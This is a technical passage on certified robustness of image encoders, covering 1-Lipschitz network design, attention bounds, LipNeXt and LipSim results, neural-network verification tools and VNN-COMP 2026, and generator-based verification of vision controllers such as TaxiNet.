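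‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ for every image x and every perturbation δ.

Engineers call such an encoder 1-Lipschitz. Choosing 1 loses no generality, since multiplying the embeddings by L gives an encoder with constant L.

This bound on the embedding requires no computation for individual images. Certifying a class label requires one forward pass, a single run of the network. Suppose the class scores form a 1-Lipschitz function of the image, and the gap between the two highest scores is M. A perturbation of size ε moves the vector of scores by at most ε. The gap shrinks most, by √2·ε, when the highest score falls and the second-highest rises by the same amount. So no perturbation smaller than M/√2 can change the label. Randomized smoothing and formal verification of an unconstrained network both need far more computation per image.

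A large lead alone does little to show that a label is stable. When Brau and colleagues compared two classifiers on one small photograph, an ordinary network's lead fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a 1-Lipschitz network's label was guaranteed out to 0.24. Even a 1-Lipschitz network can have correct certificates with radii close to zero if it is trained with an ordinary loss, so designers use losses that reward a lead of at least √2·ε, where ε is the radius they want.

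### How to keep a layer from stretching distances

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W. Its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. Spectral normalization divides W by this norm, which makes the constant 1. The usual way to find the norm is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by W and then by the transpose of W until the vector lines up with the direction that W stretches most.

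Power iteration approaches the norm from below. If it stops early, the divisor is too small, so the layer's constant stays slightly above 1 and the certified radius is too large. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the norm from above. They also describe an audit that found exploitable errors in the published code of GloRo, a certified classifier whose underlying theorem was sound. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded more often than that percentage allows.

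Spectral normalization also tends to shrink the differences between inputs too much. A matrix with spectral norm 1 preserves the length of some vectors and usually shortens the rest. If a typical difference between two images loses 30% of its size at each layer, less than a thousandth of it is left after twenty layers. The bound still holds, but the embeddings have almost collapsed to a point. An orthogonal matrix avoids this because it preserves the length of every vector.

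A penalty in the training loss can bring W close to orthogonal, but not exactly orthogonal, so it gives no strict bound. Many designs instead compute W from unconstrained parameters θ with a formula whose result is always orthogonal, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. Ordinary gradient descent can then adjust θ, but the formula must be evaluated at every training step. Alternatively, the optimizer can update W directly while keeping it orthogonal.

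Convolutions, which slide a small filter across the image, are harder to constrain. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) proves that a convolution on a single channel, with borders that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign.

Activation functions sit between the linear layers. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but it erases every difference between two negative values. Designers of 1-Lipschitz networks often prefer functions whose slope never drops to zero, such as those that sort the values in small groups or take the absolute value of some of them.

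These restrictions might prevent a network from representing the functions it needs to. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that suitable 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function whose output is a single number. They know of no such result for outputs with several entries, such as embeddings, which have hundreds.

### Self-attention

Many current vision encoders are transformers, which cut the image into patches and turn each into a vector called a token. In their self-attention layers, the output for each token is a weighted average of all the tokens, with weights that depend on dot products between tokens. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant.

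Their proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. The output for token i is then the average of all xⱼ with weights proportional to exp(a·xᵢ·xⱼ), where a is a learned constant. At xᵢ = 0 all weights are equal, and the output changes with xᵢ at the rate

a · Var(x₁, …, x_N) + 1/N.

The variance has no upper limit. With a = 1 and three tokens at −10, 0 and 10, the rate is 67, and with tokens at −100, 0 and 100 it is 6,667. A small change in xᵢ moves the weight from one of the other tokens to another faster when those tokens lie further apart.

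Pixel values are bounded, so a transformer that only receives images can still have a finite Lipschitz constant. But Luo and colleagues point out that the known bounds grow with the number and magnitude of the tokens. Transformers use layer normalization to limit token magnitude. This step divides each token by the spread of its entries, so its gain grows without bound as the spread approaches zero.

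Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens. If both tokens pass through the same learned matrix before the comparison, the layer has a finite Lipschitz constant, but their bound on it grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens. A 224 × 224 image cut into patches of 16 × 16 pixels gives 196 tokens. For a single attention head with 64 numbers per token, the bound is about 24 times a product of the norms of the weight matrices. A designer who wants a constant of 1 has to shrink the weights, which also shrinks the signal.

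Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, keep the dot product but subtract the result from the token. With y for the other tokens and A for a learned matrix, their layer is

new x = x − η · (weighted average of Ay), with weights proportional to exp(x · Ay),

where η is now a step size. The average moves with x at a rate given by a variance, just as in the proof by Kim and colleagues. In one dimension the new x therefore has slope 1 − η·Var, which lies between −1 and 1 as long as η·Var is at most 2. Keeping η below 2 divided by the largest possible ‖Ay‖² ensures this. Furuya and colleagues also prove that stacks of such layers can approximate any single-number function with the same Lipschitz properties on a bounded domain.

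The constant of 1 applies when one token changes and the others stay fixed. Changes in the other tokens have a separate constant, which is finite but depends on the domain and the depth. Rain on a lens alters every patch, so a certificate for the lane-keeping car would have to add both effects.

Experiments on text suggest how much the constraint reduces accuracy. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports a language model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 that reached 21% accuracy on internet text. An ordinary model of this kind reached 39.4%, and matching that accuracy raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. The true constant is probably far smaller, but a certificate can only use the proven bound. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Some vision designs drop attention. *LipShiFT* (2025)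 and LipNeXt instead exchange information between patches by shifting some channels of the image sideways.

### Scaling embeddings to unit length

Many encoders end by dividing each embedding by its own length, and this step can undo the work of all the layers before it. Let u and v be two raw embeddings whose lengths are at least m. Then

‖u/‖u‖ − v/‖v‖‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖ / m.

Scaling embeddings to unit length multiplies an encoder's Lipschitz constant by at most 1/m, where m > 0 is the length of the shortest raw embedding. For raw embeddings u and v, the nearest points in the ball of radius m around the origin are m·u/‖u‖ and m·v/‖v‖. Moving two points to the nearest points of a convex set never increases the distance between them, so these points are at most ‖u − v‖ apart, and the unit vectors are at most ‖u − v‖/m apart. The factor 1/m cannot be improved, because a small sideways step of size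 t turns a vector of length m through an angle of about t/m. If the shortest raw embedding has length 0.1, a 1-Lipschitz encoder can become a 10-Lipschitz one.

The minimum length must hold for perturbed images as well as clean ones. This is easy to check for a 1-Lipschitz encoder, because a perturbation of size ε changes the raw length by at most ε. A clean embedding of length 1 + ε is therefore long enough to keep the constant at 1.

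Adding a fixed vector to every raw embedding raises m, but it also makes the embeddings point in more similar directions. If the raw embeddings have length 1 and the added vector has length 100, any two scaled embeddings are within about 0.02 of each other. The constant is then tiny, but so is the separation between embeddings, which the head needs.

### LipSim

*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) introduced a 1-Lipschitz encoder for judging how similar two images look. It started from DreamSim, which joins the embeddings of three transformers and measures the cosine distance between the results. DreamSim agrees well with human judgment, but it is easy to attack. On 500 photographs, perturbations of Euclidean size 1 produced an average distance of about 0.6 between an image and its altered copy, a distance that normally separates images with different content.

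Ghazanfari and colleagues trained a 27-layer 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce DreamSim's embeddings on unlabelled photographs (distillation). They then added a fixed vector to its output, scaled the result to unit length and fine-tuned the network on human judgments. If the length before scaling is at least 1, a perturbation δ of one image changes its cosine distance to any other image by at most ‖δ‖. Otherwise the system abstains, though this never happened on their test images.

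In each test triplet, people had chosen which of two variants was closer to a reference image. For unit-length embeddings, the difference between the two cosine similarities is the dot product of the reference's embedding with the difference between the variants' embeddings. A perturbation of size ε on the reference therefore changes the difference in similarity by at most ε times the distance between the variants' embeddings. The certified radius is the observed difference in similarity divided by that distance.

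DreamSim matched the human choice on 96.2% of the triplets and LipSim on 85.6%, so the constraint lowered agreement by more than ten percentage points. Under an attack of size 0.5, DreamSim fell to 46.3% and LipSim to 82.9%. At size 2, they fell to 0.9% and 72.2%.

The certified scores are much lower. The LipSim version with 85.6% agreement was certified to choose correctly on 62.9% of the triplets at radius 36/255 (0.14) and on 11.2% at radius 108/255 (0.42). Training for larger margins raised the score at the larger radius to 23.5% but lowered the clean score to 82.9%. The true worst-case score lies between the score under attack and the certified score, which is a wide range for LipSim, because an attack may miss the worst perturbation and a certificate may fail to cover a safe image.

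### LipNeXt and the price in accuracy

ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, is the usual large-scale test for image classifiers. Hu and colleagues built LipNeXt to bring 1-Lipschitz networks to this scale, after earlier designs had stopped improving at much smaller sizes. Each block mixes the channels of the image with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of the channels by one position up, down, left or right, and then undoes the mixing. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and an absolute-value activation. The shifts have no parameters, but removing them lowered the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

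The optimizer moves the orthogonal matrices along the set of orthogonal matrices. An exact move requires a matrix exponential, which is slow to compute. But training a large network uses small steps, for which the first few terms of the exponential's series are accurate enough. The matrices drift slightly from orthogonality, so the program resets each one to the nearest orthogonal matrix after every pass through the data.

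The table compares LipNeXt with two earlier 1-Lipschitz networks, LiResNet and BRONet. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly with a certificate at the stated radius. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt model for each radius.

| Network | Parameters | Trained with generated images | Clean / certified, radius 36/255 | Clean / certified, radius 1 |
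|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

1-Lipschitz classifiers are still much less accurate than ordinary ones on ImageNet. The best reaches 57% clean accuracy, while ordinary classifiers have long exceeded 80%. Requiring a radius of 1 instead of 36/255 lowers accuracy by another 16 points.

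Hu and colleagues reply that accuracy keeps rising with size. On a subset of 400 classes, widening the network to 16 times as many parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, and clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%. This is real progress on an approach that many had considered unable to scale, but the gains are small relative to the increase in size. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 0.9 points of certified accuracy at the small radius and 1.3 at the large one. LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters as the BRONet trained with generated images, but its certified accuracy at radius 36/255 is only half a point higher.

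More data may help as much as more parameters. On CIFAR-10, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters lowered its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. When they added generated images to the training set, a larger network again did better. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 that found each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy.

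LipNeXt uses 16-bit arithmetic in training to save time. Brau and colleagues warn that the Lipschitz constant of 1 then depends on rounding throughout the process, not only in the step that computes the certificate.

### What a pixel bound is worth

If a 224 × 224 colour image is black on the left and white on the right, moving the edge between the halves by one pixel turns one column from black to white or back. That column has 224 pixels with three colour values each, so 672 numbers change by 1, and the Euclidean distance between the two images is √672, or about 25.9. A 1-Lipschitz encoder therefore guarantees that the embedding moves by at most 25.9. But embeddings of unit length are never more than 2 apart, so this bound adds no information.

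The contrast in this example is extreme, but a milder example gives the same result. Moving an edge only 50 pixels tall between two greys that differ by 0.3 by one pixel still changes the image by 3.7. A certified radius of 1 does not cover even a single pixel turning from black to white, a change of √3, or 1.7. It does cover faint changes spread over the whole image, such as noise with a standard deviation of up to about two thirds of a grey level.

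The lane-keeping loop needed η = 0.05 for a head with K = 2 metres per unit. A Lipschitz constant of 1 guarantees this only for perturbations of size 0.05 or less. Changing every pixel value by one grey level produces a perturbation of size 1.5, which is 30 times larger.

A smaller constant gives a stronger guarantee, and the task can be done with one. Suppose the edge shifts by one pixel for every 10 centimetres the car moves sideways. A movement of one metre then changes ten columns, a pixel distance of 82. For the head to output a difference of one metre, the product of the encoder's constant and K must be at least 1/82, or 0.012 metres per unit of pixel distance. A system at exactly this limit would have a useful guarantee, because noise of size 1 could shift its reported offset by no more than 1.2 centimetres.

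If a knock to the camera shifts the picture by one pixel, the same system guarantees only a bound of 0.012 × 25.9, or 32 centimetres. A perfect reading of the shifted picture would be off by 10 centimetres. The bound is loose because pixel distance grows with the square root of the shift, so a small shift produces a disproportionately large distance. The problem is worse for a painted line four pixels wide, because the distance stops growing once the line has moved four pixels.

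Brau and colleagues note that the certificate's derivation works for any distance between inputs. A distance suited to a moving camera would measure how far things move in the image, not how many pixels change.

### The scattering transform

Stéphane Mallat designed an encoder, the scattering transform, around such a measure in *Group Invariant Scattering* (2012). He and Joan Bruna applied it to images in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (2013). The transform has the form of a convolutional network, but its filters are fixed in advance, so it needs no training.

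Averaging makes the scattering transform stable. If every pixel of the black-and-white image is replaced with the average over a window 64 pixels wide, moving the edge by one pixel changes each average by at most 1/64, and the distance between the two averaged images is 3.2 instead of 25.9. Averaging alone would also wipe out all detail, so the transform first applies wavelets, which are short oscillating filters that each respond to detail of one size and orientation. It then takes the absolute value of their responses, because positive and negative ones would otherwise cancel out, and averages the results. Another round of wavelets, applied to the absolute values before averaging, recovers some of the detail that averaging loses. None of these steps expands distances, so the scattering transform is also 1-Lipschitz in pixel distance.

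The theorem concerns deformations. Let a deformation τ move the content of the image at each point u by τ(u), and call the result x_τ. If neighbouring points never move too differently, with a gradient of τ of at most 1/2 everywhere, then k rounds of wavelets with an averaging window of width 2ᴶ satisfy

‖S(x_τ) − S(x)‖ ≤ C · k · ‖x‖ · ( 2⁻ᴶ · max|τ| + max|∇τ| ).

The full statement also has a logarithmic factor and a term for second derivatives. The first term in the bracket is the largest movement as a fraction of the window, and the second is the amount of stretching. Neither term depends on the number of pixels that change. For a shift of one pixel and a window of 64 pixels, the bracket is 1/64, or 0.016. If the camera rolls by one degree around its viewing axis, the corners of a 224 × 224 image move by 2.8 pixels and the gradient is 0.017, so the bracket is 0.06 for the same window.

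Keeping only the magnitudes of an image's frequencies is a simpler way to ignore shifts of the whole picture, but stretching the picture slightly can change those magnitudes a lot. A 1% stretch lowers a frequency of 10 by about 0.1 and a frequency of 100 by about 1, which is enough to move the energy of fine detail to a different part of the spectrum. Wavelets respond to bands of frequencies that are wider for finer detail, so a slightly changed frequency mostly stays within its band.

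The theorem has several limits when applied to a controller. The constant C has no stated numerical value, so an engineer cannot compute η from the formula. The deformation must be smooth, which excludes raindrops, shadows and a lorry that covers part of the road. Fixed filters worked well on handwritten digits and textures, but learned encoders do much better on varied photographs.

A wide window also creates a conflict for lane keeping. It makes the embedding insensitive to the image shift from a knocked camera mount, but the car's sideways movement shifts the image in much the same way, and the head has to detect that movement. A larger K restores sensitivity to both. The theorem suits recognition better than steering, because the identity of an object such as a stop sign doesn't depend on its position in the frame.

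### Spectral features of a dataset

Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, derive stable features from the geometry of the data instead of the layers of a network. They link every two images within a threshold distance T of each other. They then assign each image one number so that the numbers average zero, their squares sum to 1, and linked images have numbers as close together as possible. The first two conditions together rule out an encoder that gives every image the same number.

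These numbers form the second eigenvector of a matrix called the graph Laplacian, and the eigenvalues λ₁ ≤ λ₂ ≤ λ₃ ≤ … of that matrix determine the stability. If every image moves by at most ε, links can appear or vanish only between images whose distance is within 2ε of T. Write λ⁻ for the eigenvalues with threshold T − 2ε and λ⁺ for those with T + 2ε. Up to a flip of all signs, the whole vector of features then moves by at most

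2√2 · √( (λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻) / (λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻) ).

The bound is small if changing the threshold hardly affects λ₂ and the gap between λ₂⁻ and λ₃⁻ is wide. In the ideal case, the data form two tight clusters far apart, so both λ₂ values are zero and no allowed perturbation changes the feature.

Camera frames from evenly spaced positions across a lane form a chain rather than clusters. Suppose the smaller threshold links each frame to its immediate neighbours, and the larger one also links it to the frames two positions away. For a long chain, λ₂⁻, λ₃⁻ and λ₂⁺ are roughly in the ratio 1 : 4 : 5, and the bound is 3.3. The theorem therefore gives no information for lane keeping, because two unit vectors are always within about 1.4 of each other if we can choose the sign of one to bring them closer.

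The method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs the distances between all pairs of images and a new eigenvector computation for every new image. Garg and colleagues tested it on 11,000 handwritten digits, using attacks designed for a different network, and they acknowledge that stronger attacks might do more damage. They also prove a converse result, that when the graph has few links per image and a wide eigenvalue gap, a dataset that permits any stable, non-constant feature also yields a fairly stable spectral one. After removing one outlier, they found a correlation of 0.52 across 45 pairs of digits between the spectral bound and the error of separately trained networks under attack.

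## Bounds computed for an encoder that is already trained

Most engineers train their encoders for accuracy alone, without the layer constraints that make a network 1-Lipschitz. Anyone who has the trained weights can still compute a bound on how far the output moves for a given change in the input. The methods range from very fast and very loose to exact and usually too slow to use.

A network with two neurons is enough to compare them. Its input is a single number x, and its embedding is

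z = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x).

Below x = −1 both neurons output zero, so z = 0. Between −1 and 0 only the first neuron is active, and z rises from 0 to 1. Above 0 both outputs rise at the same rate, so z stays at 1. The steepest slope is 1, so the true global Lipschitz constant is 1. If x stays between 1 and 1.2, z does not change.

### Layer norms and intervals

The first layer sends x to both neurons with weights (1, 1), and the second combines them with weights (1, −1). Each layer has spectral norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2, twice the true Lipschitz constant. As x varies between 1 and 1.2, this bound allows z to change by up to 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The bound is loose because the first layer turns a change in x into equal changes in the inputs to both neurons, and the second layer cancels equal changes.

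Luo and colleagues describe a refinement, SeqLip, that compares the directions neighbouring layers stretch most and gives a value of 1 for this network. If these directions were random, the correction would shrink the bound by a factor of about π for each activation layer. In trained networks they are not independent, so this reduction is not guaranteed.

Interval propagation tracks the lowest and highest value each neuron can take. For x between 1 and 1.2, the first neuron's output lies between 2 and 2.2 and the second's between 1 and 1.2. Their difference is therefore bounded between 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 and 2.2 − 1 = 1.2, a range of width 0.4. This takes little more work than running the network twice. But the calculation pairs the highest value of one neuron with the lowest of the other, although both depend on the same x and can never take those values together.

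### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation, used by the CROWN family of methods, bounds each neuron's output between two straight lines and substitutes these lines through the layers, so that the final bound on z is a linear function of x. A neuron whose input is positive throughout the range needs no such lines, because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. For x between 1 and 1.2, this applies to both neurons, so the method computes z = (x + 1) − x = 1, which proves that z is constant over this range.

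The bounds are looser when a neuron's input can have either sign. If the input y runs from l < 0 to u > 0, then ReLU(y) lies below the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and above the line a·y for any slope a between 0 and 1. Suppose x is between −1.5 and 0.5, so that both neurons' inputs can have either sign. The upper line for the first neuron is 0.75x + 1.125. With a = 0.75, the lower line for the second is 0.75x, so z is at most 1.125. Bounding z from below in the same way gives z ≥ −0.125, while the true range is 0 to 1. Choosing a = 0 or a = 1 would loosen the upper bound to 1.5. A later version, α-CROWN, improves the slopes by gradient ascent.

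### Semidefinite programs

A semidefinite program is an optimization problem with a constraint on the signs of a matrix's eigenvalues. LipSDP, which dates from 2019, uses one to bound the Lipschitz constant of a whole network at once. Suppose two inputs differ by d, and the outputs of the two neurons differ by s and t. The slope of ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so s(d − s) and t(d − t) cannot be negative. Adding twice each of them to the squared change in z gives

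(s − t)² ≤ (s − t)² + 2s(d − s) + 2t(d − t) = d² − (d − s − t)² ≤ d².

So z never moves further than x, and the computed constant of 1 is exact. The program finds the multipliers, here 2 and 2, that give the smallest provable constant. It can also find local constants if we first narrow each neuron's slope limits to those that hold in a given region. For x between 1 and 1.2, both slopes are exactly 1, so s = t = d and the bound on the change in z is zero.

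According to *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025), the amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of neurons, so doubling the network multiplies it by eight. For an encoder with 100,000 neurons, the matrix alone has ten billion entries and fills 80 gigabytes. Later methods use the fact that each layer interacts only with its neighbours to break the large program into smaller, overlapping ones.

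ul Abdeen and colleagues show that if the program is split into a separate one for each layer, each solution is that layer's squared spectral norm, so the resulting bound is no tighter than the product of the layers' spectral norms. Their own method, designed for training, checks the matrix constraints only on random low-dimensional subspaces. This saves memory, but a constraint can hold on a subspace and fail outside it, so a strict certificate would still require checking the full matrices.

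LipSDP had to be corrected after other researchers found counterexamples to its most precise version, which also allowed multipliers that couple pairs of neurons. This is why ul Abdeen and colleagues use one multiplier per neuron, as in the calculation above.

### Exact search

The remaining error in the linear relaxation comes from neurons whose sign is uncertain, and treating the signs as separate cases can remove it. For x between −1.5 and 0.5, we can split the range at zero. Above zero, both neurons are active and z = 1. Below zero, the second neuron is off, and the relaxation of the first bounds z between 0 and 1. Combining the two cases gives the exact range of z after a single split.

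Checking every case is difficult because forty uncertain neurons have about a trillion combinations of signs, and an image encoder can have thousands of such neurons. Branch and bound, the usual strategy, splits into cases only where the relaxation is too loose to settle the question. Another approach uses a general mixed-integer programming solver to choose the signs. LipMIP does this to compute exact Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks for two distances other than the Euclidean one. Luo and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard and that, under a common assumption in complexity theory, even a good approximation cannot be computed efficiently in general.

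The table gives each method's bound on how far z can move within the two ranges.

| Method | x between 1 and 1.2 | x between −1.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 0.4 | 4 |
| Intervals | 0.4 | 2 |
| Linear relaxation | 0 | 1.25 |
| LipSDP with slopes from 0 to 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Exact search | 0 | 1 |

LipSDP gives a looser bound than linear relaxation here because its Lipschitz constant has to hold for every input. But one run of LipSDP covers all inputs, whereas linear relaxation has to be rerun for each input range.

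### The size of network that current tools attempt

Verification tools answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether any allowed input shifts the car's reported offset by more than 10 centimetres. Checking the encoder and head together is better than bounding the embedding first and multiplying by K. If each of 512 embedding entries moves by at most 0.01, the Euclidean displacement can still reach 0.23, but most of it may have no effect on the head's output. A joint calculation accounts for this, just as linear relaxation accounted for the cancellation in the two-neuron network.

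*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest annual contest between such tools, which ended in July 2026. Thirteen tools competed on 553 networks and 3,618 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation on a graphics processor with branch and bound, and uses mixed-integer programs for smaller networks. SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation without splitting, came ninth. No team lists semidefinite programming among its methods.

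The table lists some of the networks. The third column gives the number of input values that may vary, and the last gives the average time allowed per question.

| Task | Parameters | Varying inputs | Questions | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a learned controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | half a minute |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 2 minutes |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 1.7 minutes |
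| Residual network for small photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 1.7 minutes |
| Image generator joined to an image network | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 17 minutes |
| VGG16, a large photograph classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 20 minutes |

These are the network sizes that tools attempt, and a network's inclusion in the contest does not mean that any tool settled every question about it. Size alone is also a poor guide to difficulty, because the number of varying inputs and the width of their ranges determine how many neurons are uncertain. The transformers in the third row are roughly a thousand times smaller than an ordinary vision transformer, so the encoders in most current systems are still much larger than those the contest covers.

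The reliability of a computed certificate also depends on the program that computes it. Nobody knows the right answers in advance, so the competition organizers can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150 points, while a correct one earns 10. An AI coding agent wrote the runner-up, vibecheck, over two months, which makes such checks more useful. Rounding adds uncertainty too. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact arithmetic while the networks run with finite precision, so the verdict in very close cases can change with the software version.

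The 2026 contest introduced a specification language in which a single query can cover several networks, or several runs of one network. An engineer could use it to ask whether updating an encoder moves the embedding of any image in a given set by more than a stated amount.

### Replacing the pixel ball with a model of the camera

All of these tools need a description of the allowed inputs, usually a ball of small pixel changes around a test image. As the previous section showed, shifting a sharp edge by one pixel produces an image far outside the balls that certificates usually cover. For the lane-keeping car, the allowed inputs should be the set of images that its camera could record at a given position. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) observes that no established method describes this set mathematically. A common substitute is a generative model,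 a network that produces an image from the state of the machine.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to TaxiNet, a network used to steer a taxiing aircraft. A camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B captures images of the runway. From a greyscale image reduced to 8 × 16 pixels, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A fixed linear rule then converts these two estimates into a steering angle.

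Closed-loop verification divides the inputs into cells, and with 128 pixels, cutting each pixel's range in half would create 2¹²⁸ cells. To reduce the number of inputs, Katz and colleagues trained an image generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. The generator's inputs are the two state variables and two further numbers between −1 and 1, which account for other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view. Feeding the generator's output into TaxiNet gives a single network with four inputs and a steering angle as output.

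The proof starts with a verification tool, which computes the smallest and largest steering angle for each cell of states, over all values of the two extra inputs. The equations of motion turn this range into the set of cells that the aircraft could reach next. A backward calculation then marks every cell from which some sequence of moves between cells leads off the runway. Each step overestimates what can happen, so every unmarked cell is safe, but some marked cells may be safe too. Katz and colleagues use this method to prove that, for every image the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and reaches an area near its centre within a few seconds.

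This proof follows the loop directly, so it needs neither an error slope nor a closed-loop gain. The theorem of Dean and colleagues uses an error slope, which they had to estimate from a grid of samples. A verification tool could in principle use the joined network to bound that slope for all generated images.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If rain on the runway produces an image that no setting of the four inputs yields, the guarantee does not apply to it. A poor generator also makes the proof easier. Katz and colleagues simplified their generator in two ways to suit the verification tools of the time, and one of the simplified versions showed signs of mode collapse, meaning that it produced too little variety. With less variety in the images, a controller is easier to certify, but the certificate is weaker evidence that the controller will work on real images.

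They respond by measuring the gap. For each training image, a verification tool finds the closest image that the generator can produce, and the distribution of these distances indicates how much of the data the generator covers. This is a sensible way to compare generators, but the training images all come from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway, so a small distance is no evidence about other runways or real cameras. The proof could include the distances by also covering every image within that distance of a generated one, but the verifier would then have to handle the 128 pixel inputs that the generator was meant to replace.

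Generators have since become much larger. The contest's networks with five varying inputs include generators that produce images of a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead of the camera. The largest joined network has 68 million parameters.

### A generator derived from geometry

In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) answer the objection by building the generator from known geometry instead of learning it. They consider a flat object of known shape, such as a road sign or runway markings, and a camera with known optics. The laws of perspective determine where each corner of the object appears in the image, and a pixel is white if it lies inside the resulting outline and black otherwise. An encoder learns from these images to recover the camera's pose (its position and orientation relative to the object).

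Their bound combines the generator with a grid of test poses:

error ≤ (δ + η)·(L_G·L_E + 1) + ε.

Here ε is the largest error at any test pose, η is the grid spacing, and L_G and L_E are the Lipschitz constants of the generator and the encoder. Two poses that produce the same image are at most δ apart. For any pose, the nearest test pose is at most η away, and the error there is at most ε. Between the two poses, the image changes by at most L_G·(δ + η), so the estimate changes by at most L_E·L_G·(δ + η). The true pose changes by at most η. Adding the three terms gives a result slightly smaller than the stated bound.

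The number δ ensures the separation that every stability guarantee needs. A triangular sign with cut corners looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees, so no encoder could tell these orientations apart. Santa Cruz and colleagues restrict the range of angles to exclude such repeats.

For this sign, they tested 1.58 million poses with a spacing of 50 millimetres. The largest position error was 375.4 millimetres. With δ = 0, L_G = 1 and L_E = 0.1651, the bound is

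50 × (1 × 0.1651 + 1) + 375.4 = 433.7 millimetres.

Most of the bound is therefore the encoder's own inaccuracy, which is large for a camera at most 1.5 metres from the sign. Classical geometric methods were much more accurate at typical poses. The best had a median error of 3.7 millimetres, compared with 57.3 millimetres for the encoder. But the classical methods failed to return a usable pose for at least 14% of the images, and sometimes misjudged the orientation by more than 60 degrees. The encoder always returned an estimate, and its orientation error never exceeded 11.6 degrees in that comparison.

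However, the constants behind the certified figure cannot all be right. The range of camera positions is 900 millimetres wide and 730 high, so it contains two positions 1,159 millimetres apart. If L_G·L_E were 0.1651, the estimates for those positions would differ by at most 191 millimetres, and at least one would be wrong by 484 millimetres or more, which is above the certified bound. Either one of the constants is too small or their units do not match. The product must be about 1 for an accurate estimator, since its output has to follow the true position, and the formula then gives 475 millimetres.

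Strictly, the generator has no finite Lipschitz constant, because pixels flip from black to white one by one as the sign moves, and each flip changes the image by a full unit however small the movement. A repaired proof could replace this constant with the largest image change between neighbouring test poses. The reported tests do not reveal the problem because they use only poses from the grid that defines ε, and none between grid points.

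A generator built from geometry leaves out part of the world, so Santa Cruz and colleagues compare its images with those from a real camera and find that corners differ by about three pixels at full resolution. They also extend the bound to images in which up to n pixels are wrong, which adds a term L_E·√n. The wrong pixels may be scattered or clustered, so the extension covers systematic sensor faults as well as random noise. They acknowledge that a large object in front of the sign, or a change in lighting across the whole image, can exceed any such limit on wrong pixels. For other objects in the background, they use masks that remove most of the clutter, and assume a limit on what remains.

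### Certified, estimated and assumed constants

The constants in this pose bound differ in how well they are established. A Lipschitz constant is certified if a proof or a sound computation shows that, for every pair of inputs in the stated region, the ratio of output distance to input distance is no larger than the constant. The product of norms, LipSDP and exact search all give certified constants. If a certified constant is too large, the machine will be more cautious than it needs to be.

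An constant estimated from sampled slopes can make an encoder look more stable than it is, because the largest sampled slope can never exceed the true maximum. For example, the slope of the two-neuron network is zero except on an interval of length 1, so if it is sampled at a hundred random points between −100 and 100, there is a 61% probability that every sample is zero. CLEVER, a widely used estimator, fits a statistical distribution to the largest sampled slopes to predict the true maximum. Luo and colleagues say that its estimates are often close but are not certificates. If every sample is zero, no fit can recover the nonzero slope.

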